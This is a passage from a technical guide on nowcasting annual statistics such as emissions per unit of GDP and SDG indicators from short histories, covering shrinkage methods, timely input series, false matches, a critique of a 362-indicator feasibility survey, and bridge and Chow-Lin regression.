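The simplest remedy for a short history is to estimate fewer coefficients. *How Many Variables Should Be Entered in a Regression Equation?* (Breiman and Freedman, 1983) shows that the number of predictors that minimises the prediction error is a small fraction of the number of data points. For ten or twenty annual observations, that suggests one or two predictors. A forecaster with five plausible series can put them on a common scale, average them, and estimate one coefficient for the average. This loses accuracy if the five deserve very different weights, but ten observations are too few to estimate those weights well.

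Shrinkage keeps more of the predictors but pulls their coefficients towards zero. Instead of minimising only the sum of squared errors, the forecaster minimises one of these:

ridge: sum of squared errors + *λ* × sum of *b*²

lasso: sum of squared errors + *λ* × sum of |*b*|

A larger *λ* means more shrinkage, and when *λ* is zero, both methods are ordinary least squares. Both methods shrink the coefficients, but ridge rarely makes any exactly zero, while lasso sets some to zero, which drops those predictors. The forecaster normally puts all predictors on the same scale first, because the penalty would otherwise depend on their units.

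Shrinkage helps because a coefficient estimated from a short history is noisy, and a smaller coefficient passes less of that noise on to the nowcast. With three predictors, ten observations and a true R² of 0.375, the full regression and the plain average are equally accurate, and halving all three estimated coefficients gives an RMSE about 10 per cent lower than either. With one predictor, the two methods are equally accurate at a true R² of 0.125, and halving the coefficient lowers the RMSE by only 3 per cent.

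*Better Subset Regression Using the Nonnegative Garrote* (Breiman, 1995) compares ridge with subset selection, which keeps some predictors without shrinking their coefficients and drops the rest. Small changes in the data can greatly change the equation that subset selection produces, while ridge is very stable. Breiman's method, which shrinks some coefficients and removes others, predicted better than subset selection on real and simulated data. Stability matters for an annual nowcast that the forecaster re-estimates after each release, because one new value should not change half the predictors in the model.

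Lasso can fit a model with more predictors than observations, as Hyndman's post points out, but the model may not forecast well. The forecaster also has to choose *λ*, usually using data from the same few years, and can easily choose badly. With a very short series, it may be better to settle on strong shrinkage in advance.

Some coefficients need no estimating at all. For emissions per unit of GDP,

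growth of the ratio ≈ growth of emissions − growth of GDP

The coefficient on GDP growth is −1 by definition once emissions growth is in the equation. A forecaster who has GDP figures for the missing years can subtract GDP growth directly and use the whole history to model emissions. Theory or earlier research may suggest values for other coefficients, though less reliably. With one predictor, a value fixed in advance predicts better on average than an estimated slope if it is within about one standard error of the true slope. The standard error is large when the history is short, so a rough value may be good enough. Pooling data from several countries is another way to get better coefficients when no single country has enough years.

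### Extending the series backwards

Hopp and colleagues recommend investing in backcasting, which extends a series to years before it began. For their emissions series, ten more years of growth rates would increase the number of observations from 18 to 28 and lower the true R² needed for three predictors from 0.19 to 0.12.

The best method is to recalculate the earlier years from the original records with the current definition. If those records no longer exist, the forecaster can link an older published series to the new one in a year that both cover. For example, if the old series is 40 in 2000 and the new one is 44, multiplying all earlier values by 1.1 removes the jump and preserves the old growth rates. The rescaled values are real observations, provided that both definitions respond to events in a similar way. The forecaster can check this if the two series overlap for several years.

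A third method estimates the earlier values with a model based on related series. These estimates may be good enough for a historical chart, but they add little or no evidence for a nowcast. If someone estimated 1990s emissions from industrial production, a nowcasting model trained on those estimates will show a close relationship between the two, because the estimates were calculated from that relationship.

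Real observations can also be too old to help. An economy that has moved from coal to gas, or from factories to services, may now produce a different change in emissions for the same change in output. Suppose a forecaster has ten recent observations and one predictor, and can add ten older observations in which the predictor varied about as much. Adding the older ones makes the estimated slope less noisy but pulls it towards its old value. By a rough calculation, they improve the nowcast if the true slope has changed by less than about one and a half times the standard error of the estimate from the recent observations alone. The forecaster cannot measure that change precisely with so few observations, so knowledge of how the economy and the statistic have changed is a better guide to how far back the data should go.

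## Whether timely explanatory series exist

A series is useful for estimating a target's missing years only if it meets five conditions:

1. It has a reason to move with the target, such as a common cause or a definition that connects them.
2. It comes out before the target for the same reference year.
3. It shares enough past years with the target for a forecaster to estimate the link.
4. It covers the same places as the target, or at least those that account for most of its movement.
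5. The link is stable, so that the missing years follow the same pattern as the past ones.

Hopp and colleagues expected most SDG indicators to have suitable series. They rated finding such series as "highly likely", "likely" or "unlikely", based largely on whether researchers often model the topic, and described the ratings as only a starting point. A published model suggests that related series exist, but they may not be timely, because researchers explaining past poverty or disease can use data released later than the target. A forecaster still has to check the release dates and the other conditions.

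### Coverage and stability

Timely data on a few countries can give a wrong estimate of the world total. According to Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), a summary of estimates by an international research team, fossil CO2 emissions will fall in 2026 by 1.3 per cent in the United States, 1.5 per cent in the European Union and 1 per cent in Japan, but rise by 4.4 per cent in India. It puts the fall in the world total at only 0.4 per cent. Someone with timely data on only the three rich economies would expect a fall about three times as large.

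The final model in the emissions trial by Hopp and colleagues used nine series, none of them from China, which now produces 32 per cent of the world's fossil emissions. The series came from France, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, Singapore, South Africa, the United States and the OECD as a whole. The model missed an unusually large fall in emissions per unit of GDP in 2014. Hopp and colleagues suggest warm winter weather and lower coal use in China as possible reasons, and none of the nine series measured either.

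The link can also vary by country and by size of area. *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement* (Fiaschi, Parenti and Ricci, 2026) compared satellite measurements of light at night with official local GDP or income in five countries from 2012 to 2019. It estimated the elasticity, or the percentage difference in economic activity associated with a one per cent difference in light. The elasticity was close to one in Italy and the United States and roughly so in Brazil, but well below one in Indonesia and Kenya. In Indonesia it was closer to one for provinces than for districts.

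Their explanation is an approximate formula:

estimated elasticity ≈ *μ* − *μκ* + (1 − *μ*)(*δ* − *μρ*/2)

Here *μ* is the true elasticity for a single small location, and *κ* is the share of noise in the light signal. *δ* measures how strongly an area's size rises with its total light, and *ρ* measures how strongly the unevenness of light within the area rises with that total. Suppose *μ* is 0.6. For single locations with a noise share of 0.2, the estimate is 0.6 − 0.12, or 0.48. For large areas the noise may average out, and if the last bracket is 0.5, the estimate is 0.6 + 0.2, or 0.8. A forecaster who applied 0.48 to provinces would be far off, even though the economy had not changed. The same problem arises with any signal measured at small locations and then added up, so it is safest to estimate the link for the same kind of area as the target.

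### Which missing years an input covers

Suppose a target is published with a lag of 30 months and an annual input with a lag of 8 months. The target's value for 2023 came out at the end of June 2026, and the input's value for 2025 came out at the end of August. On 1 October 2026, someone who wants the target's value for 2026 is missing three years of the target, 2024 to 2026. The table also includes a monthly input with a three-month lag.

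| Missing year | Annual input | Monthly input | Still to forecast with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Available | All 12 months | Nothing |
| 2025 | Available | All 12 months | Nothing |
| 2026 | Due at the end of August 2027 | January to June | July to December |

"Nothing" refers to the inputs. The forecaster still has to estimate the target from them, with some error.

The monthly input would have made a bigger difference two months earlier. On 1 August 2026, the annual input for 2025 was not yet out, so a forecaster using only the annual input would have had to forecast its values for both 2025 and 2026. The monthly input already covered all of 2025 and the first four months of 2026.

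In the earlier example, the target's yearly changes have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Over three missing years, adding the average change to the last value gives an RMSE of 3.5. An input that explains half the variance of the yearly changes lowers the error variance from 4 to 2 for each year it covers. The annual input therefore lowers the RMSE to 3.2 in August (the square root of 2 + 4 + 4) and to 2.8 in October (the square root of 2 + 2 + 4). A monthly input of the same quality gives an RMSE between 2.4 and 2.8 on either date. These figures ignore the error in estimating the relationship between the input and the target.

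The lags in this example are realistic for emissions. In the trial by Hopp and colleagues, annual emissions inputs came out after four to eight months and monthly ones after three. Some series now come out faster. Climate TRACE (2026), a coalition that publishes monthly emissions estimates, scheduled its June 2026 data for 27 August, a lag of just under two months. For an annual target, one extra month of data usually matters much less than a stronger link between the explanatory series and the target.

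### Components, general activity and administrative records

The most direct inputs are components of the target, which for emissions per unit of GDP are fuel use and GDP. Global Carbon Budget estimates emissions by fuel and country, and on 10 November 2026 it put the year's fossil emissions at 38.2 billion tonnes. It projects that emissions will fall by 1.9 per cent from oil and 0.3 per cent from gas, and rise by 0.6 per cent from coal. On its present schedule, the IEA will not have complete figures for 2026 until 2028. If world GDP grows by 3 per cent in 2026, the projected 0.4 per cent fall in emissions means that the ratio falls by about 3.4 per cent. Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) gives a range of −1.5 to +0.6 per cent for emissions growth, so the ratio could fall by about 2.4 to 4.5 per cent.

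Components also reflect shocks that other series can miss. Global Carbon Budget attributes the fall in oil emissions largely to the energy shock from the Iran conflict. A model that estimated emissions from GDP alone could not have captured this effect unless GDP also fell.

Early component data are still estimates, and their levels can change. In November 2025, *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions to set new record in 2025* (Hausfather and Friedlingstein, 2025) reported the Global Carbon Project's figure for that year as 38.1 billion tonnes, a rise of 1.1 per cent. A year later, Enerdata gave the project's 2025 figure as 38.4 billion. This increase of 0.8 per cent in the level is almost as large as the growth first reported for the year, though part of it may come from revisions to earlier years. *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) put growth in 2025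 at 0.7 per cent. Applying a growth rate from one source to the target's last official value is safer than mixing levels from two sources.

Series on general economic activity are easier to find, but their link to the target is looser. Hopp and colleagues collected almost 30 series on emissions and more than 150 on the economy. Only one of the nine in their final model, energy use by US transport, was about energy. The others included French construction, German manufacturing orders and a forecast of OECD GDP. Such series have an ambiguous link to emissions per unit of GDP, because a boom raises both emissions and GDP. The model predicted a fall in this ratio for 2020 close to the average fall in 2014–2018, which Hopp and colleagues attribute to the pandemic's effect on both emissions and output. GDP growth is more clearly relevant to a poverty rate.

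Running a government produces administrative records such as border counts, building permits and tax receipts. Saboin, Guerrero and Mazzocca (2026), in *Nowcasting Real GDP Growth in The Bahamas*, collected 140 series on tourist arrivals, three on construction and 29 on public finances. Their charts show GDP growth moving closely with total arrivals, construction permits and government revenue. Tourism dominates the Bahamian economy, so it makes sense that GDP moves with arrivals. However, the charts include the pandemic, and one extreme episode can produce much of a correlation.

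Records of this kind usually count every case, so they have no sampling error. But a change in the rules can look like a change in the economy. If a government raises its sales tax, revenue jumps even when sales do not. The forecaster can often correct for this by dividing revenue by the tax rate.

### Satellite images and internet searches

Satellite and search data are available for almost every country within days or weeks, but recent evidence that they make nowcasts of annual statistics more accurate is weak.

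Giannini (2026), in *Nowcasting Italian Municipal Income with Nightlights*, tested night lights as a predictor of annual taxable income in 7,645 Italian municipalities. The income figures are published 12 to 18 months late, while NASA's monthly light data are available after about three weeks. Across all municipalities and years, light and income had a correlation of 0.92, mainly because larger towns are both brighter and richer. Within individual municipalities over ten years, the median correlation was 0.10, and 45 per cent of municipalities had a negative correlation. The within-municipality correlation is the relevant one for nowcasting, which has to estimate change over time.

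Giannini estimated the models on data for 2012–2019 and tested them on 2020 and 2021:

| Method | Uses lights | Median RMSE, million euros |
|---|---|---|
| Best neural network | Yes | 1.07 |
| Carry-forward estimate | No | 1.30 |
| Linear model with lights and last year's income | Yes | 1.33 |
| Linear model with lights, separate slope for each municipality | Yes | 1.45 |
| Linear model with lights, one slope for all | Yes | 1.78 |

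All the linear models with lights did worse than the carry-forward estimate, while the neural network did 18 per cent better. Giannini concludes that lights contain information about income but that only a flexible model can extract it. The test does not establish this, because it did not include the same network without lights.

The network may have learned only that incomes tend to rise. The figures are in current euros, so inflation alone pushes them up, and a carry-forward estimate ignores any trend. The network's predictions for the test years all lay between 0.4 and 1.8 standard deviations above each municipality's 2012–2019 average, while the true values ranged from 16 below to 33 above. In Rome, income in 2020 was half a standard deviation below the average, but the network predicted 1.3 above. These predictions look more like a common trend than a response to local lights. Adding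 the average past change to the last value would have been a better benchmark than carrying that value forward unchanged.

Fiaschi and colleagues find that lights improve predictions of local activity compared with models that use only fixed differences between areas and years. But the errors were larger in the darkest areas, and they recommend their simple conversion rule only for richer economies, where official data tend to be better. By contrast, Saboin and colleagues cite an earlier study of five South American countries in which lights and Google searches helped most where official data were scarce. The two findings are compatible, since even a weak input can help when there is little else. However, the South American study concerned GDP, not a slow annual statistic.

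Evidence on search data also comes mostly from nowcasts of GDP. Ferrara and Simoni (2020), in *When are Google data useful to nowcast GDP?*, nowcast quarterly growth in the euro area, the United States and Germany. Search data alone gave reasonable estimates in the first weeks of a quarter, before any official data on that quarter existed, and combining them with official series generally helped. But the best way to use search data depended on the state of the economy. In 2014–2016 and 2017–2018, selecting the relevant searches first was important. In the recession of 2008–2009, a model with all the search data and no official series tended to do best. A nowcaster doesn't know for certain whether a recession has begun, so it would have been hard to choose the right version at the time.

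The short lag of these data is less useful for nowcasting late annual statistics. On 1 October 2026, light data with a three-week lag run to August, while the monthly input in the timing example runs to June. The two extra months add no information about 2024 or 2025.

### Targets that lack usable inputs

Some targets hardly respond to economic or social conditions from year to year. Hopp and colleagues doubted that suitable series exist for yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a country has passed a certain law, because governments rarely reverse such decisions. Suppose 3 out of every 100 countries without the law pass it each year. The carry-forward estimate is then right for the other 97. A model that predicts which countries will pass the law can do better only if more than half of its positive predictions are correct, which is very unlikely with GDP or employment data. The legal record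 would show which countries have passed it without a model. The number of countries with the law changes more often and is a better target, if it has a long enough history.

Parliamentary seats change mainly at elections, so they also leave almost nothing for a monthly series to explain. The useful information is the election calendar and, before a vote, opinion polls and candidate lists.

A target that is hard to forecast can still be possible to nowcast. Nobody can say how many people will die in earthquakes next year, but the number and strength of a year's earthquakes are known once the year is over. Hopp and colleagues considered it feasible to nowcast the human and economic effects of disasters.

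They were less confident about aid and government spending because government decisions largely fix the amounts in advance. That could equally be a reason for optimism. Governments usually publish a budget before or early in the year it covers, so the plan itself may be the best explanatory series. A simple model is

actual spending = planned spending × share of the plan usually spent

Suppose a ministry spent 92 million last year out of a planned 100 million, and has in the past spent between 88 and 96 per cent of what it planned. If this year's plan is 120 million, the model gives an estimate of about 110 million, with a likely range of 106 to 115 million. Carrying last year's figure forward would give 92 million.

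Nowcasting spending from budget plans works only if governments publish comparable plans and mostly keep to them. Projects run late, parliaments pass supplementary budgets, and a new government can cancel programmes, as happened with the household surveys that USAID funded. Aid is harder to nowcast than domestic spending, because a donor may pay out one year's commitment over several years, and a recipient's total depends on many donors. A forecaster can check how reliable the plans are by comparing past budgets with actual spending. The comparison should use each budget as it stood when the nowcast would have been due, because later versions already reflect part of the actual spending. Where past plans were close to actual spending, budget lines do have a good input.

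### Searching through many candidates

The usual significance test shows how many candidates are likely to fit the target by chance. For a correlation *r* over *n* years, it calculates

*t* = *r* × √(*n* − 2) / √(1 − *r*²)

With 14 yearly observations, a series needs a correlation with the target of at least 0.53, positive or negative, to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level (|*t*| > 2.18). Hopp and colleagues collected about 180 series. If none of that many series were related to the target, nine would still pass this test on average.

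A stricter threshold removes most false matches but also rejects useful series. The last column below is approximate.

| Chance that an unrelated series passes | Correlation needed | Expected false matches among 180 | Chance that a series with a true correlation of 0.6 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.53 | 9 | 65% |
| 0.5% | 0.70 | 0.9 | 30% |
| 0.03% | 0.83 | 0.05 | 6% |

If the candidates are related, the average number of false matches stays the same, but the false matches come in groups. When one business survey matches the target by chance, similar surveys are likely to match it too, so a single coincidence can look like independent confirmation. The thresholds also assume independent years, so they apply better to growth rates than to levels.

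Ferrara and Simoni select search series more carefully. They test each one in a regression that already includes the official data, and keep it only if it adds something. They set the threshold by the share of false matches they will tolerate, from 0.5 to 20 per cent. They prove that the probability of keeping all the relevant series approaches one as the sample grows, but 14 annual observations are too few to rely on this result.

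In a rough comparison using Bahamian data, a broad search for series had no clear advantage over human judgement. Saboin and colleagues compared models using series that an algorithm chose from 359 candidates with ten models using 17 series they had picked themselves. The half of the algorithm's models that did best in the test had an average RMSE of 0.72 percentage points, against 0.67 for the best five models with hand-picked series. All ten models with hand-picked series averaged 1.01, but that figure isn't comparable with 0.72 because it includes the five that did worst.

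The best protection against false matches is to write down a short list of candidates before looking at their fit, with a reason for each and the direction it should move. With five unrelated candidates and a required direction, the expected number of false matches at the 5 per cent threshold falls from nine to about 0.13. A forecaster who still wants to search widely can repeat the whole search several hundred times, each time with the target's past growth rates in a new random order. If the best series for the shuffled data often fit as well as the best one for the real data, chance could explain the original result.

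## A survey of 362 development indicators against the three criteria

In autumn 2021, Hopp and colleagues applied the three criteria to the Tier 1 SDG indicators and scored how feasible each would be to nowcast. In their headline count, they rated 150 of 362 series "highly likely" to be suitable, 87 "likely" and 125 "unlikely". The scores were meant to help the agencies responsible for the indicators decide which ones to examine more closely.

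### How the scoring worked

The survey left out Tier 2 on the grounds that no historical data exist for it, but at least 66 of the 97 Tier 2 indicators had some data. The UN Statistical Commission's *Report of the Inter-Agency and Expert Group on Sustainable Development Goal Indicators* (2020) lists 130 indicators in Tier 1, 97 in Tier 2 and 4 with components in different tiers, and records that the UN database held data for 200 of these 231. At most 134 of those 200 could be outside Tier 2.

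A Tier 2 indicator can also have a long history in some countries, and the IAEG-SDGs warns that national data availability may not match the global tier. A statistical office that wants to nowcast a national figure shouldn't rule out an indicator because of its tier.

The survey has 362 entries for the 130 indicators because many indicators consist of several series, each scored separately. The indicator on water-related ecosystems has 25 series, including the areas of lakes, reservoirs and mangroves, some in both square kilometres and per cent. A few entries may not meet the Tier 1 standard because the UN files don't always show which parts of a mixed indicator belong to which tier.

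Hopp and colleagues determined the length of each indicator's history from the UN's metadata files, its SDG database and the databases of the responsible agencies. Where two sources covered different years, they combined the data, which can overstate the usable history if the definitions differ. They looked at the world figure first and considered countries and regions instead if it was missing or had too few values. A good score therefore does not always mean that a world nowcast is feasible.

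They next scored the prospects of finding explanatory series, and then gave an overall score based on all their findings. Both scores use the same three labels. Apart from the rough minimum of ten data points, they set no fixed thresholds.

In practice, the survey's cutoff was just above ten annual values. Container port traffic and the number of people needing treatment for neglected tropical diseases scored "unlikely", although each had ten. A measure of countries' readiness for health emergencies had 11 and scored "likely". Oddly, the number of speakers in lower chambers of parliament also scored "likely", with data for only 2019–2021. That may be a misprint, since most of the neighbouring series start in 2009.

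### Results by goal

| Goal | Series | Highly likely | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No poverty | 15 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 2. Zero hunger | 25 | 14 | 3 | 8 |
| 3. Health | 45 | 18 | 7 | 20 |
| 4. Education | 26 | 1 | 15 | 10 |
| 5. Gender equality | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 6. Clean water and sanitation | 41 | 27 | 1 | 13 |
| 7. Clean energy | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 8. Work and economic growth | 13 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
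| 9. Industry and infrastructure | 19 | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| 10. Reduced inequalities | 19 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| 11. Sustainable cities | 13 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 12. Consumption and production | 15 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 13. Climate action | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 14. Life below water | 7 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 15. Life on land | 32 | 5 | 4 | 23 |
| 16. Peace and institutions | 25 | 1 | 8 | 16 |
| 17. Partnerships | 41 | 13 | 15 | 13 |
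| Total | 362 | 146 | 91 | 125 |

These are the counts in the paper's goal-by-goal text. They add up to 146 "highly likely" and 91 "likely", whereas its abstract and conclusion give 150 and 87. The individual scores in its appendix also add up to 146 and 91, so these are the better figures to use.

Climate action did best because all 12 of its series had at least 16 years of data. Ten of them measure deaths and damage from disasters, and the other two measure greenhouse gas emissions.

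Clean water's high score comes almost entirely from its 25 series on ecosystems. Only two of the other 16 series are "highly likely". Most of the 13 "unlikely" ones concern water management or community participation and had four values or fewer. The appendix lists the same years, 1984–2019, for all 25 ecosystem series, even though some come from satellites and others from national reports. These dates probably describe the source as a whole, so some of the series may be shorter.

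For life on land, 23 of the 32 series scored "unlikely", again because they had too little data. The share of land covered by forest had only nine values since 1990. Fourteen of the 23 concern treaties, laws and national plans, and most of those had three values or fewer.

The education indicators show that good explanatory series are not enough. Of the 26 indicators, 25 had the top score for explanatory series, but only one, on participation in organised learning before primary school, was rated "highly likely" overall. Most countries report education data sporadically. For the 15 indicators rated "likely", the rating mainly means that a nowcast could work for some countries or regions.

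Two of the series with new data only every three to five years got opposite scores. Access to drinking water, which had annual values from 1990 to 2020, scored "highly likely", while water management, which had values for only 2017 and 2020, scored "unlikely".

### Which criterion decided

Comparing the two scores for every series in the appendix shows how much the search for explanatory series affected the result:

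| Score for explanatory series | Overall: highly likely | Overall: likely | Overall: unlikely | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly likely | 146 | 42 | 53 | 241 |
| Likely | 0 | 49 | 52 | 101 |
| Unlikely | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

An indicator's overall score is never higher than its score for explanatory series. Doubts about explanatory series therefore kept 49 indicators from being rated "highly likely", but they rarely explain an "unlikely" rating. Of the 125 indicators rated "unlikely", 105 had a favourable score for explanatory series, and 14 of the other 20 also had short or patchy histories.

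The length of the history was not the main obstacle for the remaining six series. One is the total number of seats in national parliaments, which hardly changes. The other five concern the members and committees of upper chambers, which are often appointed. The matching series for lower chambers had the same 13 years of data but scored "likely", because social and economic conditions have a clearer link to election results than to appointments.

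A short publication lag alone never led to an "unlikely" score. For example, figures on women's seats in national parliaments came out monthly with a lag of about one month and still scored "likely".

Of the 91 series in the "likely" group, 29 measure aid and other official finance, 21 have patchy data for individual countries, 20 concern disasters, 10 concern parliaments and 11 have various other problems. A forecaster therefore can't tell from the label alone what the difficulty is. For aid, the next step is to look for budget plans, and for patchy data, it is to find a country with a long enough history.

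### Inconsistencies and double counting

Ten disaster series appear under three goals with the same years, lag and score for explanatory series, but their overall ratings differ. The appendix rates them "likely" under poverty and cities but "highly likely" under climate action. The text on climate action calls them "likely" but counts all 12 of the goal's series as "highly likely". Rating them "likely" throughout would reduce the number of "highly likely" series under climate action from 12 to two, and the survey's total to 136. Rating them "highly likely" throughout would raise that total to 166.

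Other series appear more than once. The United Nations' *SDG Indicators* page now lists 251 indicators, but only 234 are unique because some are listed under more than one goal. The repeats in the survey include raw material consumption, renewable energy capacity, biodiversity finance and developing countries' voting rights in international organisations.

Removing the repeats changes the overall results very little. The table below treats the disaster series as "likely". Its last row counts each indicator once, using the best score among its series.

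| Way of counting | Highly likely | Likely | Unlikely | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 150 | 87 | 125 | 362 |
| Individual scores in the appendix | 146 | 91 | 125 | 362 |
| Each repeated series counted once | 132 | 79 | 123 | 334 |
| Each indicator counted once | 64 | 30 | 41 | 135 |

Between 39 and 47 per cent are "highly likely" by any of these counts, and roughly two thirds are at least "likely". The results for individual goals are much less robust. Neither climate action nor clean water would stand out if the UN had divided its indicators into series differently.

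Some individual entries are unreliable too:

- **Health:** The text describes the coverage of essential health services and of treatment for substance use as "likely". Both are "unlikely" overall in the appendix, for lack of data. The text seems to have used their scores for explanatory series.
- **Emissions per unit of GDP:** The appendix gives data for 2000–2020, whereas the pilot in the same paper found world figures only up to 2018.
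- **Remittance costs:** The text mentions just over four years of quarterly data. The dates in the appendix, from late 2015 to early 2021, cover 22 quarters, or five and a half years.
- **Attacks on journalists:** According to the text, this indicator had one year of data and no annual lag. It is missing from the appendix, which gives the same details for a different indicator, on laws about public access to information. The lag for attacks on journalists is therefore uncertain.

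A forecaster can use the survey to find candidates, but should check the years and the lag at the source before building anything.

### What a good score means

A score of "highly likely" means that the data for a nowcast appeared to exist in autumn 2021, not that anyone had shown a nowcast to be accurate. Hopp and colleagues fitted no models for the survey, and their pilot covered only one series, on emissions.

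The survey also had no criterion for how much a target changes from year to year. Total land area scored "highly likely" because it had annual data since 1961, but it barely changes. The baseline for mangrove area, presumably a fixed reference value, also scored "highly likely". The carry-forward estimate would be almost perfect for both. Yet the number of parliamentary seats scored "unlikely" because it hardly changes.

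Before building a model, an agency could therefore calculate how far off the carry-forward estimate would have been in earlier years, with and without the average past change. This takes minutes once the agency has the data, and would probably rule out many of the 146.

### What has changed since 2021

Tier 1 has grown from 130 indicators to 165. The UN Statistical Commission's *Joint report of the Inter-agency and Expert Group on Sustainable Development Goal* (2025) adds that the database had data for 232 of the 234 indicators in October 2025. These are the most recent changes:

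| Review | Indicators that moved fully into Tier 1 |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Water quality; income growth of the poorest 40 per cent; investment promotion for developing countries; statistical capacity |
| November 2025 | Mobile phone ownership; systems for tracking spending on gender equality; government spending on essential services; sanitation and handwashing |

The changes the United Nations reported for 2024 were all moves from Tier 2. In 2025, the first two indicators also moved from Tier 2, while the other two previously had components in different tiers. The part of another indicator that covers representation in the public service also moved up. All of these would now fall within the survey's scope, but some may still have fewer than ten years of data.

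Some of the "unlikely" series may have become long enough because time has passed. The table uses the years in the appendix to project how many values they would have if annual publication continued without gaps, so the current database may differ.

| Series | Years in the survey | Values then | Values if complete to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe food insecurity | 2014–2019 | 6 | 11 |
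| People needing treatment for neglected tropical diseases | 2010–2019 | 10 | 15 |
| Container port traffic | 2010–2019 | 10 | 15 |
| Fossil fuel subsidies | 2015–2019 | 5 | 10 |

Container traffic looks like the best candidate of the four, because it is closely related to trade and industrial production, and data on both are published quickly. Food insecurity would barely meet the survey's informal minimum, and a model of it would have to be very simple.

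Forest cover may also have enough data now. According to the appendix, a full set of figures for 2021–2025 was due in 2025, which would bring the total to 14 values. But the forest share changes so slowly that a nowcast would add very little.

Waiting for more data helps much less when an agency publishes only every fifth year. The series on suicide and road deaths had five values each, for 2000, 2005, 2010, 2015 and 2019. At that pace, they would not reach 11 values until about 2049, unless the agency also released the years in between. The series on degraded land had one value in the survey, for 2015, and the UN's 2026 figures add another for 2019.

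An indicator's prospects can also get worse. A series on family planning scored "highly likely" in 2021, but most of the data on contraceptive use had come from the household surveys that lost their US funding in 2025. The series' recent values may depend more on models and less on new observations.

Nobody appears to have published an update of the survey. The best place to start one would be the 53 "unlikely" series that had a top score for explanatory series, because their main problem was a short or patchy history. Counting how many values each of them has now would show which ones deserve a trial.

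## Estimating an annual figure from monthly and quarterly series

Suppose a country has published an annual series up to 2023, a ministry wants values for 2024 and 2025, and a related monthly series runs to June 2025. Forecasters have four common methods for linking the two series. The methods differ mainly in how they treat the individual months and how many coefficients they require forecasters to estimate from the short annual history.

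### Bridge regression

A bridge regression turns the monthly series into an annual one and then uses ordinary regression. It takes four steps:

1. Average the monthly input over each calendar year and calculate the growth of that average, *x*.
2. Regress the target's yearly growth, *y*, on *x* over all the years that have both: *y*ₜ = *a* + *b* *x*ₜ + *e*ₜ.
3. Forecast the input's missing months, for example from its own recent growth, and complete the average for the unfinished year.
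4. Put *x* for each missing year into the equation and apply the predicted growth to the last official value.

Suppose the regression gives *a* = −2.5 and *b* = 0.5, with growth in per cent. The input grew by 1 per cent in 2024, so the predicted growth of the target is −2 per cent. With six forecast months, the input grows by 2 per cent in 2025, which gives −1.5 per cent. If the last official value was 100, the estimate for 2025 is

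100 × 0.98 × 0.985 = 96.5

Errors accumulate as in the earlier three-year example. With a typical error of one percentage point a year, the range is 95.2 to 97.9 if the errors are independent and 94.6 to 98.5 if both are in the same direction. Errors in the coefficients always affect both years. If the true *a* is −3, the model overestimates growth by half a point each year and the final level by one point.

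For the third step, the International Monetary Fund's *Quarterly National Accounts Manual* (2017) recommends estimating the missing months of the indicator rather than the missing value of the target, so that later revisions come only from new source data. It also advises against simply extending past trends, which makes the estimates artificially smooth. The manual concerns early estimates of quarterly GDP, but the same reasoning applies to annual figures.

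Six missing months matter less than one might expect. A rise in January lifts the average for the whole year, while a rise in December lifts only one month of it. The growth of the annual average is therefore approximately a weighted sum of 23 monthly growth rates *z*:

*x* ≈ (*z*_Dec + 2*z*_Nov + … + 12*z*_Jan + 11*z*_Dec, year before + … + *z*_Feb, year before) / 12

If monthly growth rates are independent and equally variable, the squares of these weights show how much of the variance of annual growth is already settled:

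| Months of the current year available | Share of variance settled |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 6 | 92% |
| 9 | 99% |

The table covers only the input, not the error in estimating the target from it. The assumption of equal variability fails in a year like 2020, when output could fall in a single month by many times the usual amount.

### UNIDO's nowcasts of manufacturing value added

UNIDO uses a close relative of the bridge regression to fill the last year or two of manufacturing value added, the part of GDP that factories produce. Boudt, Todorov and Upadhyaya (2009) proposed the method, and Todorov (2020), in *Nowcasting Manufacturing Value Added across countries*, describes how UNIDO applies it. Each country has its own equation:

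manufacturing growth = *a* + *b* × GDP growth + *c* × last year's manufacturing growth + *e*

GDP is already annual, so there are no months to average. But for the most recent one or two years, UNIDO takes GDP growth from the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*, where the figures are also nowcasts. If *b* is 1.2 and the IMF's growth figure is off by one percentage point, the manufacturing estimate is off by 1.2 points before counting any error from the equation.

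The lagged term also makes errors accumulate faster. With *c* = 0.3, a one-point error in the first missing year adds 0.3 points to the error in the second. If the equation's own errors are independent and typically one point a year, the level after two years is off by about 1.6 per cent, compared with 1.4 per cent without the lagged term.

Todorov sets three requirements besides a low average error. Revising a single past figure should hardly change the nowcast, the result should be plausible given the country's history, and the method should work for every country, not just on average. UNIDO therefore tested six models, each with two ways of estimating the coefficients, on about 200 countries. It measured the average percentage error and how often the error exceeded 10 or 20 per cent.

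The best results came from growth rates, a rolling window and a robust estimator. A rolling window uses only the most recent years, in case the link between manufacturing and GDP has changed. A robust estimator gives less weight to observations far from the general pattern, so that one misreported year does not distort the fitted line. Todorov does not report the estimation errors behind this ranking, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

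Rolling windows and robust estimators can both lose useful information when the history is short. UNIDO's *National Accounts Database* starts in 1990, so a country with complete data to 2023 has only 33 growth rates, and a rolling window discards some of them. A robust estimator may treat a real crisis as an outlier, although crisis years can contain the best evidence of how manufacturing responds when GDP falls.

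The central bank of Nepal has tried estimating annual GDP from 11 monthly indicators, using both a bridge equation and a dynamic factor model. Budha and Byanjankar (2024), in *Nowcasting Nepal's GDP*, found that the nowcasts followed actual GDP and were comparable to other organisations' forecasts.

### Chow-Lin extrapolation

Statistical offices often need quarterly figures that add up to the official annual ones. Gregory Chow and An-loh Lin published a method for this in 1971, and it can also carry an annual series forward. It assumes that the target has unobserved quarterly values *q* that follow a quarterly indicator *z*:

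*q*ₜ = *a* + *b* *z*ₜ + *u*ₜ, with *u*ₜ = *ρ* *u*ₜ₋₁ + *ε*ₜ

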